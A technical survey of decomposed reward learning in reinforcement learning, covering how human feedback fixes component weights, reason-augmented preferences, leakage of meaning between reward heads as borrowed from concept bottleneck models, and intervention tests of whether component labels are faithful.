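A is ahead by 2 on speed and B by 2 on smoothness, so adding the two heads with equal weights gives a tie. But people prefer B. Further questions about speed or smoothness would not reveal this, since they never ask anyone to trade one for the other. The overall answers do:

```
2 w_speed − 2 w_smooth = −1
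3 w_speed −   w_smooth = 1.5
```

The solution is w_speed = 1 and w_smooth = 1.5. Two pairs are enough here because they involve different trade-offs, as the rank condition requires. Less consistent answers would shrink both weights by the same factor, but the ratio of the weights would still determine which behaviour is best.

The ratio does not measure how much people care about each quality. If the smoothness raters had been twice as consistent, the "smoothness" head would have doubled in scale and its weight would have fallen to 0.75, with no change in anyone's preferences.

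### What other kinds of answer fix

| Feedback | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A score per component | each clip's return on that component, in rating points | what a point is worth compared with other components |
| A comparison on one component | differences between clips on that component | a constant, the scale and the weights |
| An overall comparison with a reason | differences in the total, and which component mattered most | the exact contribution of each component |
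| Credit for events | when a component's reward arrived | the weights, and any events nobody marked |

Scores avoid the free constant that comparisons leave, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Graded comparisons, in which people say how much better one clip is than another, are a compromise. In user studies, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found that rewards learned from graded answers predicted people's later answers better than rewards learned from choices did.

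Feedback on a specific event, such as "the stumble at step 40 lowered smoothness by two points", gives one entry in the grid of time steps and components from the section on summed returns. An overall score for smoothness gives only the total of that component's column.

A reason carries information about the weights that a comparison on one component lacks. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, ask which feature was most responsible for a preference, and model the answer as

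P(reason is i) ∝ exp(β w_i |G_i(A) − G_i(B)|).

For clips A and B, the weighted differences are 2 for speed and 3 for smoothness, so people should usually name smoothness.

If raters don't give reasons, even a richer overall answer leaves the components ambiguous. Drago and colleagues let raters call two clips incomparable when each is better in some way. Under their model, and with sufficiently varied clips, these answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the difference between them, but not its scale or which objective is which. Because the scale is unknown, each recovered objective can be a mixture of the true ones. For example, if the true objectives are speed and smoothness and the learned difference is half its true size, the recovered "speed" is three-quarters speed and one-quarter smoothness. With three or more objectives, infinitely many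 sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead asks for overall comparisons under several stated weightings. In principle, this separates the components, just as changing the weights in a known reward does. A program can easily answer as if speed counted for 62% and smoothness for 38%, but a person probably could not.

### Preferences with reasons

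The most detailed recent test of reasons comes from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a fixed language model to turn a reason such as "keeps a firm grasp" into a vector ψ, and a description of the task into a vector θ. A trained network turns each clip into a vector φ, and the clip's reward is φ·θ. The method splits this reward into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

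```
r_reason = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖²
r_rest   = φ·θ − r_reason
```

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to r_reason, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. The strict version also pushes r_rest to be equal for the two clips. The looser version only pushes the winner's margin over the loser to be larger in r_reason than in r_rest.

Hwang and colleagues trained on three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, using 2,000 comparisons per task. They then tested the reward on a fourth task, Pick-Place, without collecting any comparisons for it. The table shows how often each learned reward ranked two clips correctly, averaged over three runs.

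| Method | Push | Push-Wall | Pick-Place-Wall | Pick-Place (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Reasons as an extra loss | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

Average accuracy on the training tasks was between 78% and 81% for every method. ReCouPLe gained 7 to 8 points on Pick-Place-Wall but lost 5 to 7 on Push-Wall. Its advantage was clearer on the new task, although even the strict version ranked a third of the pairs wrongly. Using the reasons as an extra loss hardly helped on that task, so the reasons alone were not enough.

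A program, not a person, generated these reasons. It calculated how much each component of the true reward had contributed to the winner's lead, then drew a reason at random, favouring larger contributions. The result therefore assumes that raters can identify what drove their preference and report it fairly accurately.

ReCouPLe also doesn't produce components that sum to the total reward. Reasons with similar meanings are likely to have similar vectors, so the parts for "avoids collisions" and "keeps clear of obstacles" would overlap, and adding them would count some reward twice. In the strict version, if a rater prefers B to A for its smoothness, training pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both clips, even though A is faster. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this constraint can be too severe when clips differ in many ways.

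### Overall and separate heads together

Overall comparisons are usually easier to collect than scores for each component, so it makes sense to learn from both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do this for language models. One head learns from overall comparisons of two answers, and others learn scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. All the heads share the same layers, and training minimises

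L = L_overall + (average squared error of the attribute scores).

The researchers used these rewards to train a small language model and, in a separate test, to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, and a larger reward model scored the results. Joint training beat all the alternatives in both tests. Combining scores from separately trained overall and attribute models worked less well, and for picking answers it did worse than using the overall model alone. The researchers attribute this to weak attribute scores. They report that joint training let a 7-billion-parameter model outscore a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

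A theorem in the paper partly explains the benefit. Under certain conditions, including a non-negative overall correlation between the two kinds of judgement, the average attribute score satisfies

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε.

The constants c and ε are the same for every answer. The guarantee is about the average, so an answer could score high overall and still do badly on one attribute. The experiments likewise test whether the reward leads to better answers, not whether the "coherence" head responds only to coherence. Sharing layers may even make the head less specific to coherence, because it makes leakage possible. None of this evidence comes from a control task.

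### Studies with real people

Most control studies of component feedback use simulated raters, programs that calculate their answers from the true reward. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, one simulated "teacher" in Lunar Lander prefers precise, stable landings and another prefers to save fuel. The system learns a separate reward for each teacher, but not the weights for combining them. It trains six policies with different weights and lets the user choose among them.

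The researchers also tried the system with two human teachers, who had both co-written the paper. One wanted a simulated cheetah to run fast, and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of clips in under 30 minutes. Policies trained on one teacher's answers ran as that teacher wanted, with long bounds or in a low crouch, and the combined system learned a compromise. This shows that the procedure can work with people, but because both teachers knew the method, it doesn't show how well the procedure works with ordinary users.

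Basu and colleagues tested the effect of adding reasons to comparisons by having ten students teach a simulated car to drive. The reward had seven features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Each student answered 20 comparisons without reasons and 20 with reasons, then chose between the resulting cars in ten new situations. The students chose the car trained with reasons 74% of the time.

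In a small pilot, people's comparisons were also more consistent when the system asked for reasons, with an average β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. If two trajectories differ by 0.5 in reward, a person with a β of 5.65 would choose the better one 94% of the time, compared with 69% for a β of 1.6. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

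In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) used separate scores for comfort and energy use to adjust a powered leg brace for three people walking on a treadmill. Each person tried 24 settings for three minutes each and rated their comfort from 1 to 5, while a breathing sensor measured the energy they used. The system learned a separate model of each objective and gave neither a fixed weight. It then looked for settings where neither objective could be improved without worsening the other.

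The models correctly predicted 17 of 18 comparisons between new settings, including all nine for comfort. The test was fairly easy because each person's settings came from the two ends and the middle of the predicted trade-off. One participant was most comfortable with the device switched off and most efficient with one kind of hip assistance near its maximum, so even accurate models of comfort and efficiency could not determine which setting was best for that person.

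### Problems with component ratings

A rater's overall impression can affect every answer they give, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the earlier example, D is smoother than C by 1, but C is better overall by 1.5. If raters add their overall impression to their judgement of smoothness, C's apparent advantage in smoothness becomes −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and 62% of them will call C smoother. The "smoothness" head then learns to reward speed, and collecting more answers from the same raters reduces the noise but not this bias.

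Using a different rater for each component helps only partly, because someone asked about smoothness can still see how fast the robot is. Physical measurements are safer where they exist, as they do for energy use in the exoskeleton study. Designers can also check for a halo effect by having raters compare pairs like C and D, where the better clip overall is measurably less smooth.

Components that always vary together are as much of a problem here as when only totals are known, even if the raters are unbiased. If every faster clip is also rougher, the "smoothness" head may learn to respond to slowness. The best remedy is to collect clips that are both fast and smooth, but if none are available, raters' reasons for their ratings can help.

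Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task was always the same colour, and the test swapped the colours. With two training tasks, accuracy on picking up the cube was 60.0% without reasons and 82.0% with the strict version of ReCouPLe. When the network saw only images, the figures were 16.7% and 70.7%. The 16.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the network had learned to prefer a colour. The reason given was always "the cube is larger", so vague or mistaken reasons from raters might help much less.

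Asking about every component also takes time. The exoskeleton sessions lasted three to four hours. LEMUR's main experiments used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, although 260 were enough for adequate policies. At the pace of LEMUR's human test, 3,900 comparisons could take a person almost ten hours. But ReCouPLe still reached 78.3% on the cube task with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons.

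In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect more information from each comparison by asking people which of two mushrooms is better overall, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered. A user study found no significant increase in effort from the extra questions, though choosing mushrooms is much simpler than judging a robot's movements. The researchers' algorithm assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant, and creates additional comparisons by swapping those features between the two options.

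This assumption can produce false labels. Suppose a clip wins by 3 points on smoothness, 2 on speed and 2 on fuel, and the rater mentions only smoothness. Swapping the two clips' speed and fuel scores changes the winner's lead to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, but the new comparison still lists it as the winner.

Component ratings also can't reveal an objective that nobody listed. If people dislike a noisy robot but no component measures noise, their ratings of speed and smoothness may be accurate and still not predict which robot they want. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that a method that assumes the robot's model includes every relevant feature misinterpreted feedback from simulated people when one was missing.

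Overall comparisons can reveal the gap, because no weighting of the named heads will predict them well. A designer could then train an extra, unnamed head on the overall comparisons while keeping the named heads fixed. This head would absorb the effect of noise and any errors in the other heads, so someone would have to examine the clips where its predictions are largest before naming it.

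## Leakage of meaning between reward components

A head can predict its own component well and still carry information about other components. Researchers know this problem best from concept bottleneck models, networks that predict named concepts before giving an answer. For example, a bird classifier might first predict attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then choose a species using only those predictions. If the "wing colour" output also carries other information about the species, the named concepts no longer explain the answer, and a person who corrects the wing colour may make the answer worse.

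### A definition for reward heads

The usual definition relies on mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about B from learning A. Its unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage from other concepts and leakage from the answer. For rewards, a neighbouring component takes the place of the other concept, and the total takes the place of the answer. If R_i is the true component, R̂_i the head's output and R the total, head i leaks when either inequality holds:

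```
From component j:  I(R̂_i; R_j) > I(R_i; R_j)
From the total:    I(R̂_i; R)   > I(R_i; R)
```

For heads that predict values, leakage is judged against the correct component values under a stated policy instead of the rewards. These values often depend on events that other labels name. Suppose a lander loses 0.3 points per step for fuel and γ = 0.99. With 50 steps of flight left, its correct "fuel" value is −11.8. If it is going to crash in five steps, the value is only −1.5, because a crashed lander burns no more fuel. A perfect "fuel" value head therefore responds strongly to an approaching crash, and this is not leakage.

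The next table uses rewards instead of values to keep the numbers simple. Firing the engine subtracts 1 point, crashing subtracts 10, and the four combinations are equally common in the data.

| "Fuel" head | Off, safe | On, safe | Off, crash | On, crash | Information about crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 bits |
| 2 points moved from "crash" in every case | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 bits |
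| Half the crash penalty moved to "fuel" | 0 | −1 | −5 | −6 | 1 bit |
| Small error | 0 | −1 | −0.01 | −1.01 | 1 bit |

Leakage and transfers between components overlap, but neither implies the other. The second row is a transfer without leakage, because a constant carries no information. The third row is both. The last row is a leak but not a transfer, because the "crash" head is still correct and the total is therefore off by 0.01.

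True components can be correlated without any leakage. If the engine is on in 80% of crashes and 20% of safe steps, the true fuel cost carries 0.28 bits about crashes. A head that predicts fuel cost accurately carries the same 0.28 bits, and only an excess counts as leakage. This definition therefore requires a true component to compare against. When an algorithm learns its own components, as RD2 does, errors that cancel between heads are leakage only relative to the split that somebody intended.

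Information also does not measure the size of a leak. The leaks in the last two rows both carry 1 bit, although one distorts a bar chart by 5 points and the other by 0.01. In a concept model, even the small leak can matter because later layers can amplify it. Reward components are added with fixed weights, so a leak of 0.01 stays small unless another network reads the heads. It is therefore worth measuring how much a reward head's output changes when only its neighbour's component changes, which requires the interventions described in the next section.

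### The first findings

Two groups reported the problem in 2021. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image each concept prediction depended on, and found that accurate predictions did not depend only on the relevant parts. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using just two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", after removing every 3 and 4 from the data. Both concepts were then always false, so a model that used only their meaning would have to guess, but theirs was right about 69% of the time. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats this test.

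In Lockhart and colleagues' version, accuracy was 67.3% when the concept outputs were probabilities and 50.5% when they were rounded to yes or no, so rounding evidently removed the extra information. They conclude that leakage comes solely from graded outputs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues for the milder conclusion that yes-or-no outputs also leak, though less. Both conclusions can be right for their own experiments, since a network trained on the final answer could also encode information in which concepts it gets wrong.

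### Causes

The most direct cause is training the heads on the total as well as on their labels. Suppose a lander fires its engine and crashes, so the true components are −1 and −10. The "crash" head has had few examples and predicts −5. The sum would be correct only if the "fuel" head output −6. If μ is the weight on errors in the total, the "fuel" head's output f minimises

(f + 1)² + μ(f + 6)², which gives f = −(1 + 6μ)/(1 + μ).

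The "fuel" head outputs −1.45 at μ = 0.1 and −3.5 at μ = 1. Its output includes part of the crash penalty even though its own label was correct. drQ and SAC-D avoid this because each head's target contains only its own component's reward. In concept models, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they gave the concept labels more weight relative to the answer, but levelled off above zero. Very large weights made the answers worse and sometimes raised leakage again.

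Shared layers can mix components even when the network isn't trained on the total reward. Suppose a main and a side engine each fire independently half the time, and each firing subtracts 1 point. In an extreme case, the shared layers pass a single number to both heads, and each head can only rescale it and add a constant. Passing on the sum of the two components is then as good as any other choice. Each head outputs half the sum, so when only the main engine fires, both heads output −0.5. The "side" head therefore carries half a bit of information about whether the main engine fired, while the true side component carries none. Real shared layers pass on far more than one number, so sharing doesn't force heads to leak, but it does give every head access to information about every component.

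Real-valued outputs can carry information beyond the concept they are meant to represent. A network in effect decides whether a concept is present by placing each input on a line and setting a threshold. Inputs on the same side of the threshold can lie at different distances from it, and those distances can reflect something other than the concept. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the concept was useless for predicting the answer. A classifier that received yes-or-no concepts was right 49.5% of the time, and one that received probabilities was right 85.6% of the time. In Lunar Lander, a "left leg" head might output 9.8 for contact when the craft is level and 9.4 when it is tilted. Both outputs are close to the correct value of 10, but the difference between them indicates whether the craft is tilted.

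Leakage is harder to notice when components coincide in the training data. For example, if a skilled lander always puts both legs down in the same step, a "left leg" head that has learned to respond to the right leg's sensor makes no errors. It also doesn't meet the definition of leakage on these data, because the true left-leg component carries just as much information about the right leg. The fault appears only when the craft touches down on one leg, so measuring leakage requires data in which the components have different values.

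Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much such coincidences harm reward models for chatbots. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They trained models on choices between pairs of answers, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction-following. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

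| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem barely shows on the ordinary test, where scores fall 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom, compared with 6.7 points when the qualities conflict. These models had one output rather than separate heads, so the experiment shows how correlation distorts the learned reward but not how information moves between heads. Conflicting pairs are also harder in general, which probably explains the gap in the top row.

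Finally, leakage can occur when a component is missing from the list. If people mark down noise in their overall judgements but no head is labelled for noise, training on those judgements pushes the penalty into whichever heads can express it. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five data sets and trained models with three strengths of concept supervision. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 cases. It also rose in seven of nine cases when the final layer could only add up the concepts but the true answer depended on combinations of them. Reward heads could leak in the same way when the true reward is not a sum of the components.

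### Measuring leakage

Accuracy does not reliably reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two image classifiers that both predicted essentially every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, which are exactly 0 or 1, one model kept its accuracy and the other fell 67 percentage points below what its final layer could have achieved with true concepts. The second model's final layer had been using information in the decimals of the predicted values, which the true values lacked.

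Their two leakage scores detect this without any replacement of concepts:

```
From the answer:   I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y)
Between concepts:  I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))
```

Here c_i is a true concept, ĉ_i is the prediction, y is the answer and H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of a quantity. Negative results count as zero. Across eight data sets, the first score's correlation with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced the predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The second score did slightly worse on most of them.

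These scores miss a complete swap between reward heads. If the "fuel" and "crash" heads in the four-case example swapped places, both scores would be zero, because each head would still carry 1 bit about the total and the two heads would still be independent. The definition at the start of this section covers the swap because it compares the "fuel" head with the true crash component. A simple check of each head's accuracy would also detect it, and is worth running alongside any leakage score.

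Makonnen and colleagues use a different quantity, the information that the predicted concepts hold about the answer beyond what all the true concepts provide:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

The estimate of leakage compares a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on the true and predicted concepts together. In simulations, it mostly fell as leakage was reduced, although small data sets sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information. The measure has a narrow use for rewards because it can rise above zero only when a component is missing from the list. If the total reward is exactly the sum of the listed components, their true values determine it completely, and the measure is zero however badly the heads leak into one another.

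A third approach starts with the concepts that should be least useful. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, order the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer and test whether the first few predicted concepts give better answers than the same few true ones. In Lunar Lander, the true "side" component contributes little to the total, at most 0.03 points per step, so a "side" head that predicted the total return well would suggest leakage.

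### "Cross-objective leakage" in a humanoid robot

*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses the word "leakage" in another sense. The researchers train simulated humanoids that a user can adjust while they walk by setting five weights that sum to 1, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raise one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and record the reward the robot earns on each objective. They measure cross-objective leakage as the average absolute slope of reward against that weight for the other four objectives.

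The methods compared combine the objectives at different points in training. One adds up the rewards at the start, another keeps a critic for each objective and adds up the advantages, and another adds up the separate training losses. A further method, PCGrad, also removes the parts of each objective's update that conflict with another's. The table gives averages over three training runs in each of two simulation frameworks.

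| Framework and point of combination | Response to own weight | Change in other objectives | Ratio | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions, advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, losses | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions, PCGrad | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit, rewards | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.870 |
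| MimicKit, advantages | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, losses | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.858 |

Combining the rewards first produced the most cross-objective leakage in both frameworks, even though that method has a single critic for the total and so has no component heads that could leak. The leakage measure therefore describes the robot's behaviour rather than what any head encodes.

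Some of the change in behaviour is also what the user asked for. As one weight rises from 0.05 to 0.95, each of the others falls from about 0.24 to about 0.01, so a robot that becomes less smooth when the user raises "energy" may be responding to the lower weight on smoothness. Physical links between objectives also contribute. For example, lifting the feet higher takes energy.

In ProtoMotions, the later methods halved the robot's response to the weight that changed and nearly halved its task reward, so part of their lower leakage comes from a weaker response overall. They still have the better ratio in both frameworks. Huang and colleagues suggest that keeping the objectives separate for longer prevents one from dominating the others. If the critics are accurate, however, adding the rewards first gives the same result as adding the advantages later, because both calculations are linear.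 The difference between those two methods must therefore come from how well the networks learn in practice, which the experiments do not isolate.

### Is some leakage useful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. A list of named concepts rarely contains everything needed for a correct answer, so a model that can use only those concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. Extra information therefore has to reach the answer. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and if each concept's own information stays in an identifiable part of the network that a person can change.

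To show that this is possible, Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had to classify birds from these concepts alone. The other had 500 extra unnamed outputs, and its training included a term that penalised wrong answers when the concepts were set to their true values.

| | Named concepts only | With unnamed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
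| Concept prediction score (ROC-AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The second model also benefited more when a person corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five outputs that each model weighted most heavily, and on average 4.31 of the five matched. Two copies of the simpler model with different random seeds matched on 4.45. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01. The overlap suggests that the larger model used the named concepts in much the same way as the simpler one. The similar concept scores are weaker evidence, since Parisini and colleagues' classifiers had equal scores and very different leakage.

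The argument from accuracy applies when people judge behaviour as a whole and care about something that no head represents. It does not apply to a reward that a designer has written in code, because the listed components sum exactly to the total and none has to make up for a missing one.

Suppose a robot's gait A scores 6 for smoothness and −5 for noise, while gait B scores 3 for smoothness and −1 for noise. People prefer B, which totals 2 to A's 1, but the system has only a "smoothness" head.

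| Design | "Smoothness", A and B | Unnamed remainder, A and B | Total, A and B | Apparent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful head alone | 6 and 3 | none | 6 and 3 | A is better because it is smoother |
| Leaky head alone | 1 and 2 | none | 1 and 2 | B is better because it is smoother |
| Faithful head and remainder | 6 and 3 | −5 and −1 | 1 and 2 | B is better for an unnamed reason, despite being less smooth |

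The leaky head corrects the choice, but the explanation it provides is false and would mislead a designer who adjusted the head's weight. If smoothness became three times as important, gait A would be better, by 13 points to 8. Tripling the leaky head's weight would instead favour B, by 6 points to 3, and the designer would get a quieter robot rather than a smoother one.

The design in the last row is as accurate as the leaky one and keeps the label faithful. It is also closest to Espinosa Zarlenga's own best example, which used 500 separate outputs for the extra information. The paper's broader definition of leakage includes such side channels, so much of the disagreement is about where the extra information should go. Other models that the paper defends store it inside the representation of each named concept, where a reader cannot see how much of the answer depends on it. That may be acceptable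 when the only aim is a correct answer, but not when somebody relies on the label to find out what an agent is being rewarded for. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about safety and misleading shortcuts are legitimate.

### Remedies and their costs

Using a separate network for each component prevents heads from mixing information in shared layers, but it multiplies the memory and computation needed and gives up any benefit from learning several predictions together. It also doesn't help when components coincide, because a separate "left leg" network can still learn to rely on the right leg.

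Restricting the inputs is more effective when the designer knows what each component depends on. A "fuel" reward head that receives only engine power cannot use height or speed directly, although engine power may be correlated with them. Value heads are harder to restrict because the correct "fuel" value depends on how long the flight will last. A value head without height and speed as inputs would leak less, but its estimates would be wrong.

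Stopping gradients takes fewer resources. A gradient carries an error backwards through the network to adjust its weights, and a programmer can block it at any point without blocking the predictions that flow forwards. Blocking the total's error before it reached the named heads would have kept the "fuel" head in the earlier example at −1 instead of −3.5, but the sum would have stayed wrong until the "crash" head improved. A programmer can also block a head's error from changing the shared layers. The head must then use features shaped by other components, and these may lack information it needs and still contain information it should not use.

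Coarser outputs can carry less extra information. For example, a "crash" reward head could be restricted to outputting 0 or −100. In concept models, coarser outputs seem to reduce accuracy only modestly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports 67.5% accuracy on birds with graded concepts and 67.3% with yes-or-no concepts. On a set of 100 everyday categories, the figures are 39.3% and 38.0%. Park's own model, which uses yes-or-no concepts but also learns which ones tend to occur together, reaches 72.4% on birds and 40.0% on the everyday categories. Rounding suits rewards for discrete events but not expected future rewards, which have to vary smoothly with the chance of an event.

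Lockhart and colleagues keep some of the benefit of graded outputs by running the network many times with random parts switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. On one artificial data set, where real uncertainty about the concept was informative, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. On the data set with the useless concept, accuracy stayed at chance, as it should. Averaging the results without rounding them first brought the leakage back.

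Independence penalties discourage heads from carrying information about one another, but the true components are often correlated. In the example where the engine is on in 80% of crashes, the true "fuel" and "crash" components share 0.28 bits of information, so a penalty that pushed the information shared by the heads to zero would make at least one head wrong. The penalty should therefore target only the information the heads share beyond what the true components share, which requires labelled examples and a reliable estimate of mutual information.

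Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried a related method on a reward model with separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model uses one head at a time, depending on the rater's objective, and does not add them up. In the original data, raters who judged helpfulness saw mostly ordinary requests, and those who judged harmlessness saw attempts to provoke harmful answers. A head could therefore learn about the type of request instead of the quality of the answer. To discourage this, the researchers trained a second network, the adversary, to guess the rater's objective from the shared layers, while training the shared layers to make it fail:

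reward error − λ × (adversary's error).

The shared layers minimise this quantity, and the adversary minimises its own error. The tests used mismatched cases, such as the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. Separate heads did better than a single output that received the objective as an input, and the adversary improved the results further, especially when objective and request type were strongly linked. When the two coincided completely, every model scored just under 55% on the mismatched cases, not much better than guessing. The penalty can reduce reliance on a misleading correlation, but it can't replace examples in which the correlation fails. Because it hides anything that predicts the objective, it may also remove information that the heads need.

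If the list of named components is incomplete, the natural remedy is to add the unnamed head from the previous section and train it on the remainder while the named heads stay fixed. Training all the heads together is riskier because the unnamed head could come to account for most of the reward. Parisini and colleagues similarly warn that unnamed channels in concept models can bypass the named concepts altogether.

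Every explanation should show the remainder as its own bar. For the two gaits, the bars comparing B with A would be −3 for smoothness and +4 for the remainder, so a reader could see that A scores higher on smoothness and that B's higher total comes from the unnamed remainder.

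## Testing component labels by changing the state

To find out what a head responds to, a tester can intervene on the state by changing one feature, holding the rest fixed, and reading every head again. If the tester moves the monster, a faithful "monster" head should respond and a faithful "treasure" head should not. Recordings of ordinary play are a poor substitute because many features change together in them, so a head that relies on the wrong feature may never make a visible mistake.

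### The response table

A response table has a row for each head and a column for each changed feature. Each entry is the average change in a head's output over a set of test states:

```
T_ij = average of [ R̂_i(s with feature j changed, a) − R̂_i(s,a) ]
C_ij = average of [ R_i(s with feature j changed, a) − R_i(s,a) ]
```

Here R̂_i is the output of head i and R_i is the true component. T is the measured table, and C is the table that perfect heads would produce. A program can calculate C from the reward code if a designer wrote the components, but if they come from human judgement, raters also have to judge the changed states.

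A label is faithful on the tested states if its row in T matches its row in C, including the zeros. If putting a monster on the agent's square should change the "monster" head by −2, a change of +2 or −0.2 is a failure. Heads trained on human comparisons have no fixed scale, so their rows only need to match C up to one positive factor.

The weighted sum of the entries in a column equals the change in the predicted total. As with the bars in an explanation, the sum can be correct even if the separate entries are wrong.

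### Three sets of heads for Monster-Treasure

Suppose the Monster-Treasure grid has four columns, and the agent gets +2 for being on the treasure's square and −2 for being on the monster's. Three sets of heads all predict the total reward perfectly.

- The correct heads output the true components.
- In the leaking heads, "treasure" includes a quarter of the monster penalty, and "monster" has the other three quarters.
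- In the shifted heads, "treasure" has the number of the agent's column, from 1 to 4, added to it. "Monster" has the same number subtracted.

For the first two changes in the table, the agent starts on the treasure and the monster is elsewhere. For the third, neither the treasure nor the monster is on the grid.

| Head | Remove the treasure | Put the monster on the agent's square | Move the agent from column 1 to column 4 |
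|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "treasure" | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct "monster" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Leaking "treasure" | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Leaking "monster" | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Shifted "treasure" | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Shifted "monster" | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The leaking heads fail as soon as the monster moves. The shifted heads pass both tests that move only objects, because the agent stays in the same column and its column number h cancels out:

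[t(after) + h] − [t(before) + h] = t(after) − t(before)

The fault appears only when the agent moves. The "treasure" component then rises by 3 on an empty grid, which is more than the treasure is worth. RD2's criterion permits this kind of transfer, so testing its components requires moving the agent as well as the objects.

The six coordinates in the original task cannot mark an object as absent, but the tester can instead leave both objects on squares that the agent doesn't occupy before or after its move. The correct reward response is still zero.

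Averaging can again hide the fault if the tester picks the agent's old and new columns at random, because the responses to moves right and left cancel out, giving the shifted heads an average response of zero. Their average absolute response is 1.25, so the tester should record both averages.

The test also needs more than one starting state. With well-chosen shares of the total reward, the "monster" component in Grimm and Singh's method correctly falls by 2 when a monster appears under an agent on an otherwise empty square. But if the agent is already on the treasure when the monster appears, "treasure" falls by 2 and "monster" stays at 0, when "monster" should fall and "treasure" should stay the same.

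A constant that has moved from one head to the other also cancels out of every difference. The tester can detect it by reading both heads on an empty grid, where each should output 0.

### Reward heads and value heads

Moving the monster should not change the "treasure" reward predicted by a reward head, which covers only one step. It can change the prediction of a value head, which covers everything that follows, because the agent may act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue for similar reasons that definitions of counterfactual explanations made for classifiers do not carry over directly to agents that make sequences of decisions.

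The two routes from the first section show how large the difference can be. With no monster, the agent takes the short route, which has a treasure value of 1.62. If a monster appears beside the short route, the agent switches to the long one, which has a treasure value of 1.31. The correct response to the monster depends on what the heads predict.

| What the heads predict | "Treasure" | "Monster" |
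|---|---|---|
| Reward for the next step | 0 | 0 |
| Value under the agent's policy | −0.31 | 0 |
| Value if the agent always takes the short route | 0 | −0.45 |
| Value if the agent pursues each component alone | 0 | 0 |

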